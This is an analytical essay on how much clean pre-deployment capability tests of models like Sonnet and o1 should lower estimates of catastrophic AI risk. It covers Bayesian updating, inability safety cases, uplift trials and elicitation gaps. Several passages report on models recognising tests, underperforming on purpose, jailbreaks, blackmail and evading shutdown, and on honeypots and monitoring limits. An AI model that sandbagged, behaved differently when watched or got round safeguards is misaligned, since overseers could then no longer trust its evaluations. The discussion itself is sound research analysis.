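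The joint report on Sonnet supports a similar split, since testers routinely got past the model's safeguards and then found mostly modest skills. On the narrower question of whether a model has a capability, a clean result can raise a reader's estimate only if the reader believes that capable models hide their abilities so well that they test clean more often than harmless ones. This can't happen if the test has no false alarms, because harmless models then always test clean and the likelihood ratio is never above 1. If capable models tested clean 99% of the time and harmless ones 95%, a clean result would raise a 10% estimate to 10.4%.

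Standard Bayesian reasoning requires a person's current opinion to match their best estimate of their own future opinion, as the philosopher Kevin Dorst points out in *Rational Polarization*. Two people may diverge after they read a test report, but neither can expect beforehand that the report will, on average, move them in a particular direction. Somebody who knows that a clean report would lower their estimate can still be right to wait for it, since the report might not be clean. But if they are sure that every possible report would move their estimate in the same direction, they should move it that way already. Dorst thinks that people do predictably polarize and that this can be rational, but he has to give up the standard assumptions to argue it.

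## The case that clean results are reassuring

No official, company or forecaster appears to have publicly cited either joint report as a reason to lower an estimate of AI risk, although one could easily have done so in a talk or a newsletter. People who find clean results reassuring have mostly pointed to other tests, especially experiments in which volunteers tried to plan an attack or do laboratory work with and without an AI model.

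People who find clean results reassuring also tend to make modest claims. After one experiment, RAND (2024), an American research organisation, reported that language models could not then help plan a biological attack. DailyAI, a technology news site, found it "comforting" that no team in the experiment had produced a workable plan. A co-author of a newer trial, writing for METR (2026), reported that its result had led several people to revise their estimates of current risk "somewhat downwards". These statements all concern the models available at the time and one kind of harm.

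The best-known sceptics of AI catastrophe don't start from test results. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, compare AI to electricity and the internet and describe it as a tool that people can keep under control. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies by disputing, among other things, that advanced AI will spread slowly and that progress has strict speed limits. Sonnet's results on 40 hacking challenges would not settle either question.

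### Traces of danger in broad tests

A broad test should show signs of a large danger, because related skills usually occur together. A person who can break into a power company can nearly always solve a student hacking exercise. The same seems roughly true of AI models, since many benchmark scores appear to be highly correlated across domains, as the METR post notes. If so, testers don't have to examine every route to catastrophe, and Sonnet's trouble with apprentice-level hacking is evidence against a hidden ability to attack power grids.

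This argument was good for hacking in 2024, despite o1's isolated strength in cryptography. It is weaker for biology, because Sonnet scored above experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences, and it is unclear whether that was a trace of danger. Anyone who relies on traces needs to say beforehand which results would count as one, because otherwise each high score is too easy to explain away as an ordinary research skill.

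*Preparing for the "Bio Mythos" Moment*, by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, points out that a model can attack digital systems directly, whereas a biological attacker also has to get materials, find equipment and carry out protocols by hand. SecureBio therefore expects dangerous biological ability to emerge gradually, as models help with more of these steps, rather than at one clear line. Testers might measure every small increase correctly and still not know which one mattered.

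### Marginal risk

A release is responsible only for harm that would not have happened without it. The usual name for this quantity is marginal risk:

marginal risk = probability of harm with the release − probability of harm without it

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares an attacker's path to causing harm to a ladder. Every would-be attacker starts with some rungs in place, AI adds a few more, and the rungs still missing keep the attacker from doing harm. A test of dangerous capabilities should measure the rungs that AI adds. CSIS compares this with the marginal-risk approach in NIST's guidelines on misuse.

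Applied to the joint tests, the argument is that if a criminal can already use the Sonnet released in June, and the one released in October is about as good, then keeping October's off the market protects hardly anyone. This is sound for a single release, provided the two models are also alike in the skills that nobody tested. But small increases in risk add up over many releases. Suppose some group has a 2% chance of carrying out a serious attack with today's models, and each new release raises that chance by a tenth of its current value. None of the next ten releases adds even half a percentage point, so every developer could truthfully report a small marginal risk, yet after the tenth the chance is 5.2%.

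The choice of baseline therefore matters a great deal. On the British institute's non-expert hacking tasks, the newer Sonnet did slightly better than the older Sonnet but far better than GPT-4o, and all three models came out within about half a year. The companies also partly create the baseline themselves. If each may treat the others' products as given, nobody is responsible for their combined effect. A company can also tighten the safeguards on a model that it runs on its own servers, so a capability that is already public may not stay available.

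A fixed baseline avoids the ratchet, and uplift studies usually have one: what people can do with only the internet.

### The inability argument

Engineers in dangerous industries write a safety case, a document that explains why they think a system is safe. British nuclear regulation formally introduced the practice in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), and a proper safety case stays in use from the start of development until the system is retired. For AI, the simplest kind of safety case makes an inability argument, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches as the claim that a system is not capable enough to cause serious harm "even if it attempts to".

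The most detailed public version is for hacking. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI and UK AISI, and they published it in the same month as the joint report on Sonnet. They wrote that developers at the time "largely rely on" inability arguments, often without spelling them out. Their template spells one out as a chain of claims:

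1. **Objective.** Releasing the system creates no unacceptable cyber risk. The template gives no number for "unacceptable", because Goemans and colleagues think nobody can yet reliably check a model against one.
2. **Known and novel attacks.** The developer tests for known kinds of attack. For novel kinds it promises to monitor use after release, revise the safety case if something turns up, and take the system offline in an emergency.
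3. **Risk models.** Each consists of an attacker, a method and a target. In the worked example, someone with technical skills but no security training uses the system to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The developer examines at least the easiest harmful scenarios, on the reasoning that a system which can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.
4. **Proxy tasks.** Nobody can let a model loose on a real power station, so capture-the-flag challenges stand in for it, with one set for finding weaknesses and another for exploiting them.
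5. **Thresholds.** The developer finds out how well non-experts and apprentices do on the same tasks with only internet search. The system passes if it does not lift a non-expert to the apprentice's level.
6. **Test set-up.** Depending on the attacker, the model works alone as an agent, works with hints from a person, or assists a human volunteer.
7. **Execution.** The developer shows that the testers made no material errors, drew out as much ability as the risk model requires, and were not deceived by a model that underperformed on purpose.

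If every step of the argument holds, a model's failure on fairly easy tasks supports the conclusion that it could not help with a much harder crime. The margin between the two matters because users may get more out of a model than the testers did. Goemans and colleagues suggest setting the thresholds low enough that some improvement after release would still not make the model dangerous.

They also list ways the argument could fail. Testers may be tempted to choose tasks that the model does badly on. Governments keep some methods of attack secret, so a developer's list of scenarios may be incomplete. A state could train the model further on a private collection of vulnerabilities. A company that has promised to pull a product in an emergency will have strong commercial reasons not to. Other steps in the argument are only assumed, including the claim that the template covers every important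 reason a test might understate a model's ability.

Goemans and colleagues treat each claim as either true or false, and suggest that later work attach probabilities. For example, if an argument needs five independent claims and each is 90% likely to hold, the chance that all five hold is about 59% (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). The other 41% is the probability that the argument gives no support, not the probability that the model is dangerous, since a harmless model can have a bad safety case.

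The joint reports would fill in only part of this template. They contain proxy tasks, a description of the set-up and some evidence of careful elicitation. For the British hacking tasks, they contain reviewers' difficulty ratings instead of the measured human scores the template requires. Sonnet solved 36% of the apprentice-level tasks, but the reports don't show whether a real apprentice with a search engine would have solved 20% or 80% of them in the same conditions, so the argument stops at the fifth step.

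Developers now find this argument harder to make, at least about whether models can help novices with biology. METR explains that companies could until recently point to biology benchmarks on which models did worse than experts, but that by early 2026 models were beating the experts on most of them. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* likewise found that most public multiple-choice benchmarks on biological risk had quickly saturated, meaning that models score near the top and the tests can no longer show that they fall short.

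In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each released models with extra safeguards against biological misuse because they could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices. For that risk, they could no longer rely on an inability argument, which holds that the system lacks the capability to do the harm. They relied instead on what Goemans and colleagues call a control argument, which holds that the system can't do the harm given its safeguards. Although Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4, it still made an inability argument about experts, judging that the model could not substantially increase what they could do.

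### The RAND study of attack planning

Models no longer fall well short on benchmarks, so much of the reassurance has to come from studies of people using them. In RAND's 2024 study, the best-known early example, twelve teams planned a biological attack on paper, some with a language model and the internet and some with the internet alone. Experts scored the plans for viability, and RAND found no statistically significant difference between the two groups.

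On a nine-point scale, teams using one of the two models scored 0.12 points higher than the internet-only teams, and teams using the other scored 0.56 points lower. Both gaps could easily be due to chance, so they don't support DailyAI's summary that the plans made with AI were marginally less viable. The more solid finding was that no team, with or without AI, produced a plan that the experts thought would work.

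RAND warned that it had not measured the gap between what the models could do and what an attacker would need. The study could therefore show that the models fell short, but not whether closing the gap would take one year of progress or twenty. Christopher Mouton, a co-author, said the result did not rule out later models closing it.

Walsh (2024) notes that, partway through the study, the researchers saw some teams struggling to get past the chatbots' safety features, so they added a team with long experience of language models. That team scored almost double the average of the corresponding teams. RAND took this to mean that who was on a team mattered more than whether it had a model. That is a fair reading, but it is reassuring only if one expects attackers to resemble the average volunteer.

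### The 2025 laboratory trial

Someone with a written plan for making a virus still has much laboratory work to do. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test so far of whether AI helps beginners with that work. Active Site, a nonprofit, recruited 153 people in the Boston area with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally screen conversations. The other 76 had only the internet.

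Participants came to a laboratory for four hours each weekday for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The organisers gave them goals and a stock list that included useless reagents, but no protocols. The three core tasks modelled the route to building a virus from its genetic sequence: keeping human cells alive, assembling DNA into circular molecules called plasmids, and producing a harmless virus. Staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

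Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group. AI seemed to help most with cell culture, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded and 55.3% of the internet group did, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The AI group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. Hong and colleagues afterwards pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62).

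So few people finished the trial that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. If AI had no effect, a null result was about 95% likely at the usual significance threshold. A reader who thought a tripling and no effect equally likely should therefore lower the probability of a tripling from 50% to about 22%. If the choice were between a doubling and no effect, the probability of a doubling should fall only to about 40%. These figures take into account only that the result was not significant. The AI group did slightly worse, which makes the evidence against a large effect somewhat stronger.

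Supporters of the reassuring reading have a good explanation for the result, which is that much laboratory skill is tacit knowledge that people gain through practice and find hard to write down, and a chatbot can't do the physical work for them. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT that found a similar pattern among professional scientists, who use AI heavily but get less help from it at the bench.

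The best reply comes from *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), which used participants' transcripts and notebooks to re-examine the plasmid task. Participants first had to choose the right DNA fragments, which they could do entirely on a computer. Only 29 people in the AI group used a combination of fragments and a method that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded, so the success rate at the bench could be as high as 41%. It had looked like 21%, which made hands-on work seem like the bottleneck, because the original analysis counted all 56 people who had requested the correct materials. Many of those 56 had requested several fragments and then used the wrong ones.

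The models had often given wrong advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. This makes the 2025 result harder to apply to later models. People's lack of manual skill would probably remain a barrier through the next few models, but the bad advice about fragments did not last much more than a year.

In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) go further and argue that novices can learn basic laboratory skills within weeks. The trial supports this for cell culture, which more than half of the internet group managed without AI, but not for the whole sequence, which about 94% of all participants failed to complete in eight weeks.

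Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, which made the work easier than a real attempt. On the other hand, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model, and a determined attacker might learn to use the tools better. The trial also provides little evidence about people who are already experts.

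### Failed predictions and later alarms

People who repeatedly predict danger and turn out to be wrong should lose some credibility. The laboratory trial is an unusually fair test of such predictions because forecasters recorded them in advance. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 forecasters, including experts in virology and biosecurity, for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median forecast was that 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, about five times the actual figure.

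But the same people expected 12% of the internet group to succeed, nearly double the true figure, so part of their mistake was about beginners rather than AI. They were in effect predicting that AI would make success a little over twice as likely. The trial's 95% interval for that ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes their prediction. Forecasters have also underestimated AI. Parry and colleagues note that its benchmark scores have outpaced most near-term expectations. Anyone who discounts forecasters for expecting too much should also discount those who expected too little.

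The earlier clean results are more credible because government testers have since reported worrying ones. UK AISI began testing leading models in November 2023, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* contains findings much less comfortable than those of 2024. One, reported in Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, was that non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a workable protocol for recovering a virus with AI as with the internet alone. Such findings give readers less reason to suspect that the institute's tests can't detect worrying abilities or that it would publish only good news.

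The later alarm, however, came from a different kind of test. The institute had people write protocols and checked them in a real laboratory, whereas the biology results in the two joint reports came from asking models questions about ordinary research skills. The alarm is good evidence that the laboratory method works, but it doesn't show whether the 2024 questions would have detected the same ability.

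## The case that clean results say little about catastrophic risk

The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, found the joint report on Sonnet alarming. It noted that Sonnet answered questions about DNA and protein sequences at an expert level, which could help someone alter a pathogen, and that public jailbreaks easily defeated its safeguards. "Dangerous capabilities and weak safety mechanisms are a terrible combination," the group wrote. It argued that the country would have a national security crisis if expert biologists offered terrorists free help with designing a virus, and that in any other industry a company would recall a product that failed key safety tests.

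The Center went further than the evidence. The sequence questions covered ordinary research skills, Sonnet performed well below the experts on cloning, and the institutes had set no standard for it to fail. But readers who find the same report reassuring also add a standard of their own, comparing Sonnet with models already on the market and finding little new. The Center compares it with what a safe product should be, and by that standard the older Sonnet and most rival models should be withdrawn too.

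The Center's complaint was that the results were bad. Other writers argue that even spotless results would be weak evidence about catastrophe.

### At least, but never at most

When a model fails a test, it may lack the skill, or the testers may not have drawn it out. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that nobody has a principled way to tell which. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit known for warning that advanced AI could cause human extinction. On their account, successes show the least a model can do, but failures don't set an upper limit on its abilities: "an evaluation not finding a capability doesn't mean it isn't there".

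People who make this case argue that a model can become more dangerous after testing, because someone may train it further or build better software around it. Such changes raised GPT-4 Turbo's score on one hacking test from 5% to 71%. A model that narrowly fails at every part of an attack might also learn the missing pieces from examples that users give it. And testers look only for dangers they have thought of, while a language model also trained on genomic data might notice a biological threat that no expert had considered.

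Barnett and Thiergart see some hope in testing for misuse, because testers only have to be better than attackers at getting dangerous work out of a model. Companies can give testers advantages, such as a version without safety training, but those advantages disappear if an attacker steals the model. Barnett and Thiergart expect testers to outdo amateurs but perhaps not governments. They are more pessimistic about a misaligned model, meaning one whose goals differ from what its developers intended. Such a model might act on its own and use abilities that no human tester had drawn out.

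A clean result can be good evidence that a model lacks a capability, even though failure never proves inability. If a high jumper fails thirty times at 1.5 metres, she probably can't clear 2 metres, though the failures don't prove it. Kaur accepts many recent criticisms of safety benchmarks but rejects the conclusion that the benchmarks are nearly worthless. Kaur notes that after thalidomide, medicine began to require drug trials large enough to support the claims based on them, rather than deciding that trials were uninformative.

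The argument from lower bounds is therefore strongest where a model nearly succeeded or where testers did little testing, as with expert-level hacking and weapons-related biology in the joint tests. It is much weaker for the apprentice-level attacks that Sonnet failed to finish even with hints.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

The joint tests almost entirely measured what a person could get Sonnet or o1 to do. Many people who worry about catastrophe are more concerned about what a model might do when nobody has asked it for anything harmful. Researchers call this a model's propensity, or tendency, as opposed to its capability. The safeguard tests did measure one tendency, Sonnet's willingness to refuse, but only in response to malicious requests. A model that refuses every such request could still deceive an honest user or try to avoid being shut down during a harmless task.

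The distinction also limits what an alarming result can show. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that proof of an ability reveals little by itself about when, or how reliably, a system will use it. Conversely, a tendency without the matching ability does limited harm. If Sonnet could not carry out a serious intrusion, it could not do so on its own initiative either. For the 2024 models, the missing tests of tendency matter mainly to readers who already doubt the tests of capability. They matter more for a model that no one can argue is too weak to do damage.

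Testing a model's tendencies directly is hard. One method is the honeypot, a staged situation in which a model could do harm and apparently get away with it. A model that does no harm in the test may be well behaved, or it may have recognised that the situation was staged. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that honeypots can reveal misalignment but can't provide robust evidence of its absence.

*The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites measurements of a model's internal activity that were consistent with the model recognising a test in about 26% of problems on a software benchmark and 16% of a test of destructive coding. The rate was under 1% in real conversations that users of Claude had agreed to share. A model can recognise a test without behaving differently in it, so these figures don't show that any results were wrong, but they do mean that testers can no longer assume that a model behaves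 in a test as it would elsewhere. This is a bigger problem for tests of tendency than for tests of skill, because a model can hide a bad tendency just by behaving well during the test, but has to fail on purpose to hide a skill.

The main international assessment of AI risk supports part of this case. More than 100 independent experts wrote the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, with advice from a panel of nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. They conclude that current methods don't reliably identify dangerous capabilities before release, and they describe three weaknesses of such tests:

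- **Many benchmarks don't measure what they claim to.** Models can find shortcuts through multiple-choice questions, which inflates their scores, and in experiments models have also underperformed in tests.
- **Scores don't reliably predict behavior in use.** When researchers trained models to sound warmer, the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores hardly changed.
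- **Nobody can anticipate every failure.** People have got around safety training simply by putting a harmful request in the past tense.

Not all of these weaknesses make models look safer than they are. The experts write that tests often seem to overstate how useful a model is, because real work is messier than a benchmark. A would-be attacker's work is messy too. They also state that current systems lack the capabilities to escape human control, a judgement presumably based partly on tests. Their evidence ran only to December 2025, but *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), from August, similarly states that testers still struggle to predict worst-case risks and that models' awareness of tests erodes trust in some results. Both documents are good support for the claim that pre-deployment tests are unreliable, but neither shows that clean results are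 worthless.

### Models that do not exist yet

Even a perfect test of Sonnet and o1 would do little to reassure someone who expects most of the harm to come from much stronger models. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, take this position in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They see the central difficulty as "the gap between before and after" an AI becomes strong enough to kill everyone and resist correction. In their view, engineers can test their ideas on AIs that are too weak to do either, such as o1, but those ideas have to work the first time on an AI that can do both.

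Testers would like to bridge the gap by looking for precursors, which are milder abilities that should appear before dangerous ones. Barnett and Thiergart describe two ways this could fail. The dangerous ability could follow the precursor so quickly that a model passes one test and is dangerous before the next. Or the same advance could produce both abilities at once, with no warning period. They add that a test shortly before release may come too late for a misaligned model, because the company has already trained it and may have been using it internally. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) raises another concern, which it treats as fundamental: developers are trying to make the next model more capable, so a company that argues a model is safe because it lacks certain abilities may be working to add them.

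More direct evidence would be dangerous to collect. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) observes that most ways of gathering empirical evidence about the risk require building powerful AI, which increases the risk if it is real.

How much a clean result on o1 matters in the long run therefore depends largely on how sharp the gap is. Matthew Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that it isn't sharp. (Matthew Barnett is not the Barnett who wrote with Thiergart.) They compare future AI to Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which couldn't take over the world. If AI systems spend years at that level, people will be able to observe and fix problems, and to learn about each generation from tests of the one before. The three work at Mechanize, a company that aims to automate human labor with AI, so they have a commercial interest in the answer.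 Still, the worrying biology results that UK AISI reported after 2024 are some evidence for their view, because those warnings came before a disaster. They are weaker evidence about a model that might conceal its intentions.

### The charge of unfalsifiability

Almost everyone expected o1 to fall short of catastrophic ability, including people who thought that AI would eventually kill them. A test result confirming this was equally likely whether the pessimists or the optimists were right about AI risk, so it isn't evidence for either side.

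This reasoning is valid, but a person could use it to protect any belief from any evidence. *Why They Disagree* (2025) reconstructs the investor Marc Andreessen's argument that claims about AI destroying humanity lack testable hypotheses and are closer to religion than to science. Matthew Barnett and colleagues make the charge more carefully. They ask Yudkowsky and Soares for a theory whose predictions about today's systems could turn out wrong, and don't require them to produce a hostile superintelligence as evidence. They find a double standard instead. Yudkowsky and Soares call friendly behavior by chatbots a "noisy" source of evidence because companies trained the chatbots to be friendly, but they count blackmail by Claude Opus 4 and antisemitic outbursts by Grok as support for their theory. The critics say one could use the same reasoning to suspect a coworker who brings in homemade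 cookies of planning to poison the office.

The best argument for this objection comes from Yudkowsky's own 2007 essay, *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. It opens with Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and wrote in 1631 that their trials treated both fear and the lack of it as proof of guilt. Yudkowsky explains that Bayes' rule forbids this kind of reasoning. If finding a dangerous capability would raise the estimated probability of catastrophe, a clean result has to lower it.

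A person who breaks the rule by raising their estimate after every alarm and leaving it alone after every clean result will, given enough tests, become convinced of the danger even if there is none. If tests of harmless models raise a false alarm 0.5% of the time, there is a 63% chance of at least one false alarm in 200 tests, and later clean results won't bring the estimate back down.

### Small falls and rare rises

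People who worry about catastrophic risk can reply that their estimate should fall slightly after each clean result because it would rise sharply after a rare alarm. Suppose someone thinks a worry has a 10% chance of being right. Each new model has a 5% chance of causing an alarm in testing if the worry is right, and a 0.5% chance if it is wrong. The estimate then changes as follows:

| Clean results in a row | Estimate | Estimate if the next result is an alarm |
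|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 53% |
| 1 | 9.6% | 51% |
| 10 | 6.5% | 41% |
| 25 | 3.4% | 26% |
| 50 | 1.1% | 9.9% |

This person's estimate starts at 10%. The next result has about a 1% chance of raising it to 53% and a 99% chance of lowering it to 9.6%, which averages out to 10%. This person can therefore consistently be unmoved by the report on o1 and alarmed by a bad report on its successor. After one bad result, it would take about fifty clean ones to bring the estimate back to 10%.

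But the reply also implies that this person's estimate should have fallen by about a third after ten clean results in a row. Someone who is exactly as worried after ten such reports as before, with no other evidence to explain it, can't use this defence. They would have to say that the tests could not have raised an alarm at all, and then they should not treat an alarm as evidence when one comes.

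In *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, Scott Alexander uses similar arithmetic to answer people who mock repeated warnings. His example is the fear that Western weapons deliveries to Ukraine might provoke a Russian nuclear strike. If two theories start out equally likely, one giving each new type of weapon a 2% chance of provoking a strike and the other giving it no chance, three deliveries without a strike lower the probability of the first theory only from 50% to 48.5%. Alexander thinks people who give warnings should lose trust in proportion to how confident they were. Someone who said there was a 98% chance that o1 would be dangerous should have lost nearly all credibility on the subject, while someone who said 2% should have lost very little.

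Alexander also compares AI to an experimental drug. A doctor warns a patient that 100 mg may be unsafe, then 250 mg, then 500 mg, and each time the patient takes the dose and is fine. The patient laughs at the doctor, takes 1,000 mg and dies. If danger is certain to appear at some level, safe results at lower levels can raise the estimated risk of the next one. For example, if the lowest fatal dose is equally likely to be any of ten increasing doses, the first has a 10% chance of being fatal. After three safe doses, the fourth has a one in seven chance, or about 14%.

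The comparison with drugs works well for capabilities, since every drug is toxic at some dose and it would be surprising if AI never learned to hack important systems. It works less well for catastrophe, because a dangerous ability leads to catastrophe only if somebody, or the model itself, uses it and the defences fail. After a long series of clean results, a reader might therefore be just as sure that dangerous capabilities are coming, and base their estimate of catastrophe on other evidence.

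Carlsmith (2023), in *Predictable updating about AI risk*, explains that people can reasonably expect to become more worried when a risk depends on an event that is likely but not certain. For example, a person might think there is an 80% chance that very advanced AI arrives by some date, and a 10% chance of catastrophe if it does. Their estimate of the risk is 8% now and has an 80% chance of rising to 10%, balanced by a 20% chance of falling to zero.

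Carlsmith also says that people should think it at most 50% likely that their estimate will later double, and at most 10% likely that it will grow tenfold. Someone who puts the risk at 1% but is sure the next few models will frighten them into saying 10% should raise their estimate now, even if no test so far has found a dangerous capability.

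## Whether the tests drew out all the models could do

The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test drew out of a model and what determined users could draw out with better software, more steps or more attempts. If the gap was large for Sonnet and o1, the joint tests were likely to miss dangerous capabilities, so their clean results deserve little weight.

### What the institutes admitted

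The institutes admitted to more specific weaknesses besides their limited time and low spending. UK AISI used one simple agent design for its hacking tests and did not adapt it to particular tasks, although it knew of other designs that might do better.

Small faults in the set-up lowered Sonnet's scores. After running all its hacking tests on Sonnet, UK AISI found that a Python tool kept timing out and that the agent mishandled the address of the target machine. Scores rose when staff fixed both problems, which US AISI and UK AISI took as a sign that further improvements might be possible. Sonnet had also sometimes found the flag but submitted it in the wrong format, and staff manually marked those answers correct.

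The version of o1 that OpenAI supplied had worse problems, with output formatting as well as tools. US AISI and UK AISI changed the prompts and added simple ways to recover from errors, but still warned that a version better suited to tools might do better on many of the tests. They made no claims about any other version of o1.

One set of tasks suggests how far a test could understate a model's abilities. The model had to answer questions using software tools that might be faulty, and notice when they were. UK AISI ran 1,000 versions of the task ten times each. o1 succeeded in 24% of attempts, while o1-preview, an early version of it, succeeded in 73%. Yet o1 beat o1-preview at all three difficulty levels of a set of general research questions. o1 may have been worse at spotting faulty tools, but trouble calling tools at all would produce the same pattern.

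The institutes had some protection against misreading such failures, because specialists from US AISI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency read records of o1's attempts at the American hacking tasks. But nobody gave o1 the kind of step-by-step help that UK AISI's experts had given Sonnet. UK AISI could not assess the upper limit of o1's abilities, and wrote that such probing would have been more informative.

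METR had the same difficulty with o1-preview. The model did not outperform the best public model METR had tested, but METR "could not confidently upper-bound" its abilities. METR staff had substantially improved its performance with a few days' work on its agent. One of them guessed that a little effort would fix about half of the earlier models' failures that they blamed on the set-up. METR also tested o1 before its release, but the version it tested was earlier than the one OpenAI put on sale.

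### The same models in both reports

The newer Sonnet was the same model in both reports, so any change in its scores between November and December must come from the agent, the tasks, the grading or luck.

The rise in Sonnet's apprentice-level hacking score from 36% to 46% is weak evidence that better elicitation helped, because Sonnet went only from solving five of 14 tasks to six of 13. If the missing task was one that Sonnet had failed, dropping it would by itself have raised the score to 38%, and one extra solution accounts for the rest. The Cybench score rose from 32.5% to 35%, which is also a difference of one task. Even with ten attempts at each challenge, luck can easily change the result by one task.

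In December, Sonnet also solved a practitioner-level task called "trading game", but this can't be counted as a gain from elicitation because UK AISI's November results don't show whether Sonnet had failed it before. UK AISI reported in November that every model failed three tasks at practitioner level or above, but didn't name them. It listed four tasks that the newer Sonnet solved and both the older Sonnet and GPT-4o failed, and "trading game" was not among them. The task may have been one of the three that every model failed, the newer Sonnet and an older model may both have solved it, or it may not have been in the November set.

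Results on individual challenges are better evidence that the set-up mattered. On a Cybench challenge called "back-to-the-past", all four models that appear in both reports improved, and their combined successes rose from 19 in 40 attempts to 34 in 40. On another, "Delulu", none of the four succeeded more than twice in ten attempts in November, but at least one succeeded nine or more times in December. Changes that large are unlikely to be luck. US AISI might have improved its agent or repaired the challenges, but it isn't clear from the reports which.

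The older Sonnet's results changed too. It had failed all four of the tasks that UK AISI named in November, but in December it solved three of them. It solved one of those three in only one attempt out of ten, so luck could explain that success.

Other scores went down. The table shows both Sonnets' results on the tests that appear in both reports. The machine-learning averages cover the eight tasks for which both reports list scores.

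| Test | Newer Sonnet, November | Newer Sonnet, December | Older Sonnet, November | Older Sonnet, December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench, average over all attempts | 26.5% | 29.8% | 25.3% | 26.2% |
| MLAgentBench, average score | 57.8% | 48.6% | 44.1% | 30.0% |
| Searching saved websites and papers | 46% | 41% | 17% | 29% |
| Imitation Anthropic interface that steals keys | 20% | 60% | 50% | 50% |

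The fall on MLAgentBench, where the newer Sonnet's score dropped on seven of the eight tasks, is the most surprising, because US AISI had raised the message limit from 60 to 100. However, it had also stopped each attempt after two hours of running tools, whereas the November rules allowed up to ten. Training a machine-learning system takes time, so the shorter time limit may have lowered the scores more than the extra messages raised them.

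The same testers evaluated the same models about a month apart and got averages that differed by as much as 14 points. Most of the differences were much smaller, and no hacking total changed enough to make Sonnet look like an expert. If a much better agent existed and neither institute used it, both reports would understate the models' abilities in the same way, and comparing them would not reveal it.

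### Three institutes test one model

A more direct way to measure the effect of the set-up is to have several teams test one model on the same questions. The American, British and Singaporean institutes did this in a pilot exercise in October and November 2024, using Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which anyone can download (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). The questions covered school mathematics and reading comprehension, not dangerous capabilities.

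On the mathematics problems, Singapore first measured 89.9% and the Americans 96.4%, although both had used the same worked examples in their prompts. The teams compared code and found that they had extracted the model's answers differently and set different limits on how long it could write. After the corrections, Singapore measured 96.2%, so more than 60% of the errors it had first recorded were due to faults in the test.

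The teams deliberately used different prompts on the reading test. UK AISI gave basic instructions and measured 73.3 out of 100. Singapore gave basic instructions with four worked examples and measured 77.5. US AISI had the model reason before answering, spent extra time refining detailed instructions, and measured 82.7.

The model already did well on these easy tests, so the gaps might be larger or smaller for hacking. But the exercise took place in the same months as the joint tests, and two of the three teams were the same. Competent testers who were trying to agree still got scores more than nine points apart because of the prompt.

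### Larger computing budgets

Most later measurements concern how much computing a model may use during a test. Testers usually count this in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. An agent that works for hundreds of steps can use millions of tokens, because the software sends much of the record of earlier steps back to the model each time.

UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, describes an experiment with the security company Irregular. Each organisation ran some of its private hacking tasks on models released in or before November 2025. UK AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed up to 1,000 steps. When an agent's record grew too long for the model to read at once, the software condensed it so the agent could continue.

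Models solved about 8% of UK AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate, and newer models gained more than older ones. An attempt with the larger budget cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, which an ordinary criminal could easily afford.

The institute's researchers then looked beyond hacking. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six models on five benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and general expert knowledge, and added earlier results from two hacking tests. They used three simple methods: a bigger token budget, condensed records, and permission to submit up to 999 answers. They ran the experiment both with and without telling the model after each answer whether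 it was right.

Letting models submit repeatedly helped on all five benchmarks, but a larger token budget didn't help on all of them. On medical questions, every model stopped improving within the budget that testers normally allow. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a later summary of the work, suggests that extra computing helps most when an agent can check its own work, such as by running a program or trying an attack. Attackers usually get this feedback, so small budgets are especially likely to mislead testers about hacking.

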